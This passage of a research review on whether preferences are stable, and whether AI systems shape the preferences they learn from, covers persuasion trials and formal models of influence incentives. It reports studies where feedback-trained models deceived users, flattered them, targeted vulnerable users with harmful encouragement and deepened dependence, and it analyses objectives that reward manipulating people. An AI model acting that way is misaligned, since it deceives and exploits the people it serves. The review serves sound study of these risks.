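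This doesn't contradict the meta-analysis. When one lottery is plainly better, choosing it doesn't require giving up anything attractive, so dissonance theory predicts little change. Alós-Ferrer and Granic say they were testing the mere act of choosing, not hard trade-offs. Together, the studies suggest that choices alter preferences when the options are hard to compare and the person cares about both. This is a slight problem for value learning, because to learn quickly a system should ask about pairs it can't yet rank, and many of those will be pairs the user can't easily rank either.

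### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

Some preferences may not exist until someone asks about them. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students wrote down whether they would pay a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. The students seemed to know which product they preferred but not how much either was worth to them.

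In later experiments, students heard an unpleasant noise and then named the payment they would need to listen to it again. In one version with 132 participants, students first asked about 50 cents wanted 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those first asked about 10 cents. The gap did not close over nine rounds. Because the students had already heard the noise, this rules out one explanation, that people use the number in the first question as a hint about quality.

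In the experiment most relevant to path dependence, 44 students considered the same three anchors, each for a different noise. One group considered 10, then 50, then 90 cents, and the other considered them in reverse. For the last noise, the first group asked for 45 cents on average and the second for 63, even though the first had just considered 90 cents and the second 10. The earliest anchor had more influence than the latest. Since both groups had seen the same anchors, only the order can explain the difference.

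These particular results are not reliable enough to build much on. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found only very weak effects with ordinary products and none with lotteries. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

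*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results on judgments of all kinds, found that anchoring has an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remains large after corrections for publication bias. But the effect shrinks or vanishes when the anchor is a random number or when people have money at stake, and the original experiments had both features. The safest conclusion is that a first number can influence how people value unfamiliar things, but the size of the influence varies a lot with the setting.

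Even in the original results, anchors left people's rankings largely unchanged. When Ariely and colleagues asked participants to rank the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or discovering spoiled milk, the anchor did not affect where they placed it. Comparisons between products are therefore a more reliable basis for value learning than the amounts of money people say each is worth.

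### Migrants and their brands

Laboratory studies last an hour and surveys of opinion usually start in adulthood, so they provide little evidence on whether experience affects preferences for decades. *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow, 2012) uses grocery purchases to measure such lasting effects. In the United States, a brand that leads the market in one state may be a distant second in another. The researchers combined the shopping records of about 38,000 households with a survey of where people had lived. They then compared migrants with people who had stayed in the migrants' old state and people who had always lived in their new one.

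When someone moves to another state, about 60% of the gap in purchases between the two states closes immediately. Prices, advertising and what the shops stock change, and the migrant's purchases change with them. The remaining 40% takes more than 20 years to halve, and some of it is still detectable 50 years after the move.

Suppose a brand has 60% of the market in the state where a woman grew up and 40% in the state she moves to. When she arrives, the brand's expected share of her purchases drops from 60% to 48%. Twenty years later it is still about 44%, although she has had the same products and prices available as her neighbours. A model based only on her present circumstances would mispredict her purchases, and one based only on her first month in the new state would greatly underestimate how far she eventually adapts.

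These people were not randomly assigned to move. Those who already preferred Californian products might be more likely to move to California, for instance, but that kind of selection would make new arrivals shop more like their new neighbours, so it can't explain why they keep shopping like their old ones. A harder problem is that the evidence for slow convergence comes partly from comparing recent migrants with people who moved long ago, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

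This may not count as path dependence on a strict definition, because the influence of the old state seems to fade. But the effect takes over 20 years to halve, which is a good part of an adult life, and Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that such lasting preferences explain 40% of the regional variation in market shares.

### Rerunning history in parallel groups

The most convincing test of path dependence would be to run the same history twice. With one history, nobody can tell whether a song became a hit because it was better or because a few early listeners happened to play it. Researchers can approximate this test by randomly dividing people into groups that start in the same state and develop without contact with each other.

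Groups formed at random have nearly the same mix of inborn tastes. If those tastes determine the outcome, the groups' results should differ only by chance, and the experimenter can calculate how large such differences are likely to be. For example, if half of all listeners would download a certain song, two groups of 700 will rarely differ by more than about five percentage points. A much larger difference must come from what happened inside the groups. Unlike experiments that change one early event, this design doesn't require researchers to guess which event matters, because ordinary accidents supply the variation.

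Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) used this design in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, often called the Music Lab experiment. They recruited 14,341 people to a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. The rest entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All counts began at zero.

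The worlds produced different hits. The song "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came 26th among visitors who could not see any counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. When the researchers made the counts more prominent by listing the songs in order of popularity, the outcomes became more unequal and harder to predict. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

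In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) report an experiment with 12,207 new participants. They let the songs' popularity develop for a while, then reversed the displayed counts so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. Most songs' actual popularity began to shift toward the false ranking, but the very best songs recovered in the long run.

These experiments show that popularity is path-dependent, but they don't show that individual taste is. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the Music Lab data, separating the decision to listen to a song from the decision to download it. Download counts affected which songs people tried, but had no material effect on whether people downloaded a song once they had listened to it. Early accidents can therefore decide which songs a population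 ends up owning while each person's reaction to each song stays the same. Anyone who inferred tastes from the download totals would mistake differences in exposure for differences in preference.

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) applied the method to politics in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*. Across two experiments, 4,581 Democrats and Republicans said whether they agreed with statements on which the parties had no familiar position. In some groups people answered alone, and in others they could see which party's supporters had so far been more inclined to agree. Seeing this made the parties much more divided, but which party favoured a given position often varied between these groups.

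Here the history of the group did affect what individuals said they believed. Participants may have come to hold different opinions in different worlds, or they may have had the same fixed preference throughout, to side with their own party, with only the party's position depending on accidents. The second interpretation is more cautious, because participants answered on topics they had hardly considered and the researchers did not check months later whether the opinions had lasted. A system that learned only the opinions would record opposite values in worlds where the party took opposite positions, whereas one that also learned about the party loyalty would find the same loyalty in both.

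### What is stable, what returns and what depends on history

The evidence supports different answers for different kinds of preference.

| Preference | Behaviour over time | Dependence on history |
|---|---|---|
| Adult opinions on long-standing social and moral questions | Mostly settled; changed answers tend to return | Possible before adulthood, but adult surveys can't detect it |
| Church-going, socialising and party membership | Change for good more often than private opinions do | Plausible, because friends and institutions help to keep a new habit in place |
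| Self-described appetite for risk | Fairly stable ranking, with slow change | Little direct evidence |
| Choices between gambles | Weak tendency under a lot of noise | No effect of an earlier choice in a large test |
| Liking for options of similar appeal | Shifts modestly after a hard choice | Some, and it may last for years |
| Money value of unfamiliar things | Sensitive to the first number mentioned | Clear within some experiments, but replications are weak |
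| Everyday brands | Partial change at once, then slow adaptation | Strong, lasting for decades |
| New songs and new political issues | Differs between groups that started alike | Strong for groups, uncertain for individuals |

How stable a preference is seems to depend more on how long the person has had it than on how important it is. An adult has had years to form a view on abortion, and passing influences seldom change it. The same adult may have no view on a new song, a new political proposal or the price of an annoying noise, so first experiences have more influence there. Brands fit this pattern too, since the migrants kept to choices they had made for years. The preferences that look most stable today could therefore be the ones that a person's history shaped most strongly.

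The evidence is weakest where it would matter most to a system serving one person for decades, because no experiment has yet combined random assignment with long-term tracking of individuals. Experiments with parallel groups have shown how early accidents can change a collective outcome, but only over days or weeks. Studies using migration records have tracked effects on individuals for half a century, without random assignment.

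## Evidence that AI systems change the preferences they learn from

A move to another state can affect what people buy for decades. AI systems might change people in similar ways, and many also learn from the people they have changed. Kanwal and Tran argue that such systems inevitably help form the preferences they serve, but offer no new data. To test the idea, researchers have to separate changes that the system causes (influence) from changes that would have happened anyway (drift). Randomised trials do this because drift affects the control group too.

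Most trials so far have measured beliefs or attitudes, which can change while preferences stay the same.

### Switching a feed on and off

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the social network X. In the summer of 2023, its users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered these posts and added others. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three quarters had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment and the rest the chronological one, so the team could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

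Switching it on made people's views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. For example, they became 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Their party identification and hostility towards the other party did not change. In a University of St.Gallen statement, the researchers suggest that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

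Switching the algorithm off moved people an estimated 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a margin of error of about 0.04. If attitudes depended only on the current feed, it should have moved them about 0.12 standard deviations in the liberal direction.

Part of the explanation seems to be that people who switched to the algorithm began following conservative activists. The team found that these people's chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Going back to the chronological feed would therefore not have restored what they saw before. This may also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effects.

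These results suggest path dependence, but the lasting change may be in the list of followed accounts rather than in the person's taste. A user who cleared the list might return to their earlier views. The comparison is also weaker because people had chosen their original feeds themselves. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for age, education and similar differences, but the groups might have differed in unmeasured ways, such as their desire for control. A more direct test would switch the algorithm on for some people and later switch it off for the same people.

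It is also unclear whether preferences changed. A person's ranking of political priorities is closer to a preference than their opinion about a criminal investigation is, but they could rank immigration higher because their belief about how serious the problem is has changed.

### How quickly persuasion fades

Chatbots can change attitudes much more than the feed did, at least for a while. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with British policy proposals from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with an AI or human persuader. The human persuaders included champion debaters and professional canvassers. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

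Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the participants rated the same proposals again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), reports that 36% to 42% of the immediate persuasive effect remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking to about 40% of its size each month, about 0.01% would remain after ten months (0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001). Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 14% remained. The experiments used different AI models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts.

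Much of the change was probably in people's beliefs. The more checkable claims a persuader made, the more attitudes moved, and accurate and inaccurate claims worked about equally well. When the team limited the AI to human reply length and speed, it lost its advantage over coached debaters. Hearing many new claims would change someone's mind about a policy even if their aims stayed fixed. A value learner that recorded the new attitude as a new value would preserve the effect of those claims, including the false ones.

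Behaviour can respond differently from attitudes. In another of the team's experiments, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI models and conversation styles and found no correlation between their effects on attitudes and their effects on behaviour. In a second experiment, giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for changing behaviour. A system that learns from what people do may therefore pick up little of the change that attitude surveys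 detect, or may pick up changes that the surveys miss.

Two other trials followed people for shorter periods. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that people's moral judgments were still different about two weeks later, but the researchers planned the sample by assuming a large effect, which required only 35 people for one of the main tests. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) tested animated AI characters on 576 Americans, who chose more sustainable products immediately after talking to one. Two months later, the clearest remaining difference was among people who had talked to the beluga whale character, but only half the participants returned.

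### Influence that users do not notice

AI systems can also change attitudes without an open attempt at persuasion. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, asked 2,582 people to write about issues such as the death penalty. Some had an assistant that suggested sentence completions favouring one side. In a survey after the task, this group's attitudes were closer to the assistant's position.

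Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. This is an eighth of the scale's range, similar to the immediate effect of Hackenburg's AI persuaders. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, participants did not notice that their opinions had shifted, and explaining the bias to them before or after the task did not reduce the effect. Asking users whether a system has influenced them is therefore unreliable. Participants were surveyed right after the writing task, so the study can't show whether the new attitudes lasted.

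### Wanting more while liking less

The clearest changes are in people's preferences about AI itself. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a language model. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team added or subtracted a fixed pattern in the model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship. The warmest version joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have lived experience, while the coldest was formal and distant.

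In the first session, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions of the model 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold, relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had come to like the warm versions less and the cold ones more. Yet users of the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended and, at the end of the month, were more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points out of 100. In a separate group that had only one conversation, the model's warmth made no detectable difference to this interest a month later.

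If a system learned from how much people wanted further contact, the warm versions would therefore look increasingly successful, even as people's ratings of how engaging they were declined. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training systematically overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. This fails the durability test, and such a failure could occur within a month.

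The team also classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they wanted the AI more while liking it less. Most of these people would probably have shown this pattern with either a relationship-seeking or a relationship-avoiding model. There was one additional case for every 23 people who had the relationship-seeking kind instead of the other, which implies rates of roughly 25% and 21%, respectively. The relationship-seeking models had no discernible effect on emotional or social wellbeing, and letting the model remember earlier conversations changed little.

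Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The researchers conclude that talking to AI makes people more willing to choose it again.

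Participants' initial preferences suggest another reading. The group sizes in the paper imply that about 68% of the people who talked to the AI had initially wanted an AI, compared with about 62% of those who talked to a person. The share wanting an AI therefore barely rose in the first group and fell by 17 percentage points in the second. Most of the gap between the groups came from people who talked to a human stranger and then wanted to do so again.

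In a longer trial with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those with personal topics, and from 24.9% to 34.4% among those who could talk about anything. It hardly changed among those with impersonal topics (20.2% to 19.0%). The trial recorded what people said they would choose, but did not track whom they actually turned to.

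Shi and colleagues call such choices path-dependent, meaning that past experience affects future choices. Their results don't settle whether the choices are path-dependent under the definition that concerns long-run preferences. Many participants also found the AI more supportive than they had expected, so a new belief about the AI could explain their choice without any change in taste.

### Training on feedback from the people a system influences

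The researchers in these human trials did not retrain the AI systems on the changed answers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied such retraining with simulated users. One language model talked to the users, another played them and gave a thumbs up or down, and a training algorithm made approved replies more likely. The researchers started with a model that developers had already trained to behave safely and repeated this process over several rounds.

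Training rewarded the model for user approval regardless of how it obtained it, and harmful habits appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs and told others that a failed booking had succeeded. In one set of experiments, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and gave them that encouragement, while continuing to give everyone else sensible advice.

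Common tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no deterioration. Mixing safety examples into training reduced the harm only slightly. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked better, but sometimes led the trained model to manipulate users more subtly.

The simulation made vulnerable users fairly easy to find, because their backgrounds implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The simulated users also had no lasting preferences for the model to change. In most cases the model exploited fixed weaknesses in how they gave feedback, the form of corruption that distorts reports of preferences.

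Later work with real people supports the assumption that users sometimes reward such behaviour. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model, which readily endorsed their actions, or a less flattering one. People who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher and were more willing to use it again.

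The sycophantic answers changed people's beliefs about who was right and their intentions to act on those beliefs, both measured immediately. Nobody had established who was at fault in these real conflicts, so some people may have had good reason to feel vindicated. In a second experiment, 804 people judged written scenarios in which other readers had found the person to be in the wrong, and the sycophantic answer shifted their judgments even more. Training on user ratings would favour the sycophantic model in both cases.

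### The lock-in hypothesis

If a system influences many people and then learns from them, a population might become stuck with the same ideas. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, define lock-in as a state in which some beliefs or values become dominant and persistent while the alternatives die out. They suggest language models could cause it by learning people's beliefs and repeating them back with added authority.

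In their mathematical model, one AI and 100 users try to estimate an unknown quantity from noisy evidence. The AI combines the users' beliefs, giving each a weight λ₁, and each user combines the AI's answer, with a weight λ₂, with their own evidence. A weight of 1 means accepting the other party's stated confidence at face value. The users make one mistake, which is to treat the AI's answer as independent evidence when it already contains their own views. Each trip around this loop therefore multiplies existing confidence by

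100 × λ₁ × λ₂

If both weights are 0.05, the result is 0.25. Evidence passing through the AI then counts 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + …, or about 1.33 times. The group is overconfident, but new evidence can still correct it. If both weights are 0.2, the result is 4. Confidence in the old answer then quadruples each time it passes through the AI, while new evidence arrives at a steady rate and never corrects the early errors. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group reaches the truth if the product is at most 1 and almost surely fails to if it is higher. In the second case, as in the urn, early accidents determine what everyone ends up believing.

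With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause lock-in. The threshold is this low because the model assumes that the AI gives each user the same weight however many there are. If the AI instead divided a total weight of 1 equally among its users, 100 × λ₁ would equal 1, and lock-in would require λ₂ to exceed 1, meaning that users would have to trust the AI more than its stated confidence justified. The model also concerns a quantity with a true value, so it applies to preferences only by analogy.

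The team then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, each with opinions on four controversial topics. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority" that secretly got its views from them. On every topic, their opinions converged near one extreme. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but the team had told the copies how much to trust the authority, and people might be more sceptical.

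Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the diversity of the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model.

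A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other changes. In all six of its estimates, diversity fell after updates, but only two of the drops were statistically significant, and the drop on the main measure was not (p = 0.07). Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what caused the drops. Their measure captures which subjects people raise more than which side they take, so it could fall because people discuss fewer subjects, even if they don't agree more. The team did not observe OpenAI training its models on these conversations, but assumed that they resembled the data it did use.

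### How strong the feedback is now

A feedback loop is complete only if a system changes people, the change lasts until the next round of training, and the system learns from it.

| Study | What moved | Last measurement | Did the system learn from the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Political attitudes and accounts followed | End of seven weeks' use | Not measured |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Attitudes and donations | Up to ten months later | No |
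| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Attitudes | Right after the task | Not measured |
| Kirk and colleagues | Desire for AI companionship | End of four weeks' use | Not measured |
| Shi and colleagues, long trial | Stated choice of AI or human | End of 28 days' use | Not measured |
| Cheng and colleagues | Beliefs and intentions | Right after the conversation | No |
| Williams and colleagues | Feedback from simulated users | During training | Yes |
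| Qiu and colleagues, real conversations | Subjects people raised | Over one year | Assumed |

It is well established that AI systems influence people, but a single conversation seems to have too weak an effect to start a strong feedback loop. If a company retrained its model ten months after a persuasive conversation, only about a seventh of the immediate change in attitude would remain for it to learn from. Daily use could renew the effect before it faded, and the feed experiment shows that a system can also change what people see later. The loop is probably strongest for people's desire to use AI, because their feedback and repeat visits directly reward the system that increased it. There is much less evidence that AI changes what people value in the rest of their lives.

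None of these trials measured a complete loop in which a system influenced real people, retrained on their changed behaviour and then influenced them further. They also did not show whether people would still rank outcomes differently once everyone had the same facts, which would help separate new preferences from new beliefs. To test for path dependence, an experimenter could randomly assign new users to different systems for a month, then give everyone the same system for several years and see whether their preferences converged.

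## Which preferences to serve when a person changes

Even if a trial proved that an AI system had changed what its users want, its designers would still have to decide whether it should serve the old preferences or the new ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces the problem with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. If the assistant obeys, it ignores the earlier instruction, which she gave for exactly this situation, but if it refuses, it overrules an adult's decision about what she eats.

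In a second version of the story, a company has trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. In training, soothing her worries about her health led to more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her. Alice ends up eating badly and is sincerely content. She approves of what the assistant did, although the Alice who first asked for help might have been horrified.

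### A decision process with changing rewards

An ordinary Markov decision process has a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which has a separate reward function R_θ for each "cognitive state" θ the person can be in. The system's actions can affect both the state of the world and the person's cognitive state at the next step.

A cognitive state includes beliefs, moods, preferences and anything else that affects how the person rates events. Carroll and colleagues agree that learning a new fact or having just eaten shouldn't normally count as a change in what someone wants. They group them all together because current reward-learning methods can't reliably separate them.

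Each reward function rates every possible step, including steps that the person would go through in a different cognitive state. A sober person can have firm views about how friends should treat them when drunk, and may disagree with those views once drunk. If one policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, the designer can choose it. Otherwise the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and the designer has to decide which reward functions' ratings count. Adding θ to the description of the state helps a program predict the ratings, but the designer still has to make that decision.

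Carroll and colleagues separate influence from drift by using an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing at every step. The person may still change under this policy, and the probabilities of the different possible changes are the person's natural evolution. A policy influences the person if it alters those probabilities. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. The definition does not depend on motive, so it also covers influence that is only a side effect.

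### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a believer at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary outlook.

| | Rating of doing nothing | Rating of showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob the believer | −100 | 100 |

Ordinary Bob doesn't want to see this material even if he became a believer, while the believer wants to see it even if he lost his faith. No policy is best for both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

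There are three obvious ways to add up the ratings. Real-time reward uses Bob's rating of each step at the time it happens. Initial reward rates every step as Bob would have at the start, and final reward rates every step as he would at the end. If Bob starts with his ordinary outlook and the process lasts three steps, the totals are as follows.

| Objective | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
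|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Initial reward | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Final reward | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

Under real-time reward, the system should turn Bob into a believer if there are three or more steps. Over H steps, influencing him yields 100H − 200, while leaving him alone yields 10H. With two steps, influence yields −100 + 100 = 0, which is less than the 20 from leaving him alone. With 100 steps, it yields 9,800, compared with 1,000.

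Final reward is worse still, because it rewards the system for influencing the person even if there is only one step. The system shows Bob a conspiracy theory, he comes to believe it, and in retrospect he gives it 100 points.

Optimizing for his initial reward protects Bob only because the system learned his preferences before he became a believer. If it had learned them afterwards, the best policy would be to show him conspiracy theories forever. If he returned to his ordinary outlook, the system would convert him again, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences from time to time wouldn't necessarily free him, since as a believer he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

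### The reluctant poet

Initial reward can also go wrong when the initial preferences are respectable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but once he was living as a poet, he would hate it.

Derek initially rates a life of poetry highly, so under initial reward the assistant gets him writing. Once he is living that life, he rates it at −10 per step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him, and after 100 steps his total is −1,000.

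A system that ignores any later change in preferences can still have a reason to cause one. It changes Derek's preferences because he can't get what he originally wanted without becoming someone who doesn't want it.

Derek accepted the unhappiness in advance, and a good friend might help him try, but the friend would probably reconsider after a miserable year. A system that serves only his initial preferences would never reconsider. Optimizing real-time reward works better here because the system would leave Derek alone, but the same objective led the system to make Bob a believer.

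### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Similar existing methods | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The sum of the person's ratings at each moment | Recommenders that use reinforcement learning | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The whole history, as the person rates it at the end | RLHF, if each word is a step | Any influence is fine if the person approves afterwards |
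| Initial reward | The whole history, as the person rated such things at the start | Learning a reward model once, then optimising it over a long period | Lock-in, or lasting dissatisfaction |
| Natural-shifts reward | The sum of the ratings the person would have given at each moment without the system | Some experimental recommenders | Can't help people improve on their natural evolution, and can still influence them |
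| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the natural evolution unchanged | None; a new proposal | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's present rating of the next step alone | Most recommenders; RLHF, if each answer is a step | Ignores later harm, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | The whole history, by one chosen standard | Methods that correct for people's biases | Somebody has to choose the standard, and serving it can still change people |
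| Unambiguous improvement | No possible version of the person does worse than under inaction, and no such policy is better for one version without being worse for another | None; a new proposal | Often permits only inaction |

RLHF appears twice because it can match either final reward or myopic reward, depending on what counts as a step. If each word is a step, it matches final reward, since the labeler judges the whole answer after reading it, and the model can get a higher reward by flattering or misleading the labeler along the way. If the whole answer is one step, it matches myopic reward, since training ignores everything after the answer. Either way, training gives the model an incentive to influence the labeler, who may never be its user.

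These matches are approximate. They assume, for example, that the system can work out a person's cognitive state from what it observes, and that different people change according to the same rules. The second assumption resembles Molenaar's first condition for ergodicity, which real populations rarely meet.

Carroll and colleagues tried the objectives on five small examples, including those of Bob and Derek. Only constrained real-time reward and unambiguous improvement never led to behaviour the researchers judged undesirable. The first avoided it by choosing the default action in all five examples, and the second chose the default in four.

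### Long and short horizons

Real-time reward was safe for Bob when the system added it up over two steps, but not over three. This number of steps is called the horizon, and Carroll and colleagues prove that long horizons cause the same problem in a broader class of cases.

Their *Theorem 1* concerns a person with two possible cognitive states, in a world with finitely many states and no randomness. The person starts in the first cognitive state, and a certain action permanently moves them to the second. Suppose some policy earns a higher long-run average real-time reward per step after the change than any policy can earn without it. Then for every sufficiently long horizon, every policy that is best under real-time reward causes the change.

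The proof compares a one-off loss with a permanent gain. If changing someone loses 1,000 points and then earns 2 extra points per step, the gain makes up for the loss after 500 steps. The proof doesn't strictly cover Bob's case, because he recovers when the system does nothing, but the arithmetic is much the same. Discounting later rewards doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to change him. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no time limit, converting Bob earns 800 points and leaving him alone earns 100. Converting him earns more for any discount factor above 0.55.

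The permanence of the change matters more. Suppose Bob's belief wore off after one step, whatever the system did. Converting him repeatedly would then earn −100, 100, −100, 100 and so on, which averages zero, so leaving him alone would be better at every horizon. A system that maximises real-time reward therefore has more to gain from influencing preferences that stay changed than from influencing those that soon revert. This means that path dependence increases the incentive to manipulate people, as well as making them harder to learn about.

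Keeping a system's planning horizon short makes some kinds of influence worse. Suppose a reader gives an ordinary news story 2 points and a clickbait story 3. After falling for clickbait once, the reader is disillusioned and gives every later story 1 point. A system that considers only the next step chooses clickbait. Over ten steps, starting with clickbait earns 3 + 9 × 1 = 12 points, while ten ordinary stories earn 20. Carroll and colleagues use a similar example, and note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

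Even the system with the ten-step horizon would get its highest total, 21, by ending with clickbait, because the reader's disillusionment would come after the ten steps it counts. It can avoid this by making a new ten-step plan at every step, so that it never reaches the last step of a plan.

A longer horizon can also make possible influence that takes many steps, such as building an addiction, so a designer who lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait may introduce something worse. Sometimes influence is the better choice only at intermediate horizons. In one of the constructed examples, inaction earns 1 point per step, while influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually turning negative. Influence earns more in total than inaction only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

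It is also not always obvious how far ahead a system is planning. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose videos one at a time, which appears to be a short-horizon method, but it used predictions of how long the viewer would keep watching in that session. A system like this collects data on the results of its choices, updates its predictions and chooses again, so each round improves on the previous policy. If the predictions are accurate and the environment doesn't change, the process ends at the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find. Real recommenders don't fully meet either condition, and how much this limits their influence is unknown.

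### How much depends on the invented numbers

Bob's ratings are made up, so the result could depend on the numbers chosen. Ordinary Bob's rating of conspiracy theories hardly matters. If it were −10,000 instead of −100, converting him would still produce a higher total under real-time reward, but only from the 113th step. The believer's rating matters more. If it were 5 instead of 100, conversion would never produce a higher total, because the believer would be less satisfied than ordinary Bob is with nothing.

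The result therefore depends on comparing how satisfied two versions of Bob are. A defender of real-time reward could say that converting Bob is the right thing to do if the believer really is ten times as satisfied. Carroll and colleagues reply with a case in which real-time reward favors influencing a person even though both versions of that person prefer inaction. In the first cognitive state, the person gives inaction 5 points and a certain influencing action 0. The action moves them to a second state, in which they give inaction 25 points and the action 20. Over ten steps, constant inaction earns 50 points, while influencing the person nine times and then stopping earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185.

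The extra 20 points might mean that life is better in the second state, or only that the person scores more generously in it. Comparisons can't settle which, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, and adding 20 to every score given in one cognitive state leaves all its predictions for that state unchanged. A system that maximises real-time reward may therefore be relying on a number that was never in the data. A recommender that counts clicks avoids this problem only because its designer fixed the value of each click.

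Another objection is that if ordinary Bob dreaded becoming a believer, he would give a lower rating when the horizon was longer, low enough to rule out conversion. But if he can adjust his ratings like this, so can the believer, and each could keep changing his ratings to outweigh the other's.

### Weighing the selves against each other

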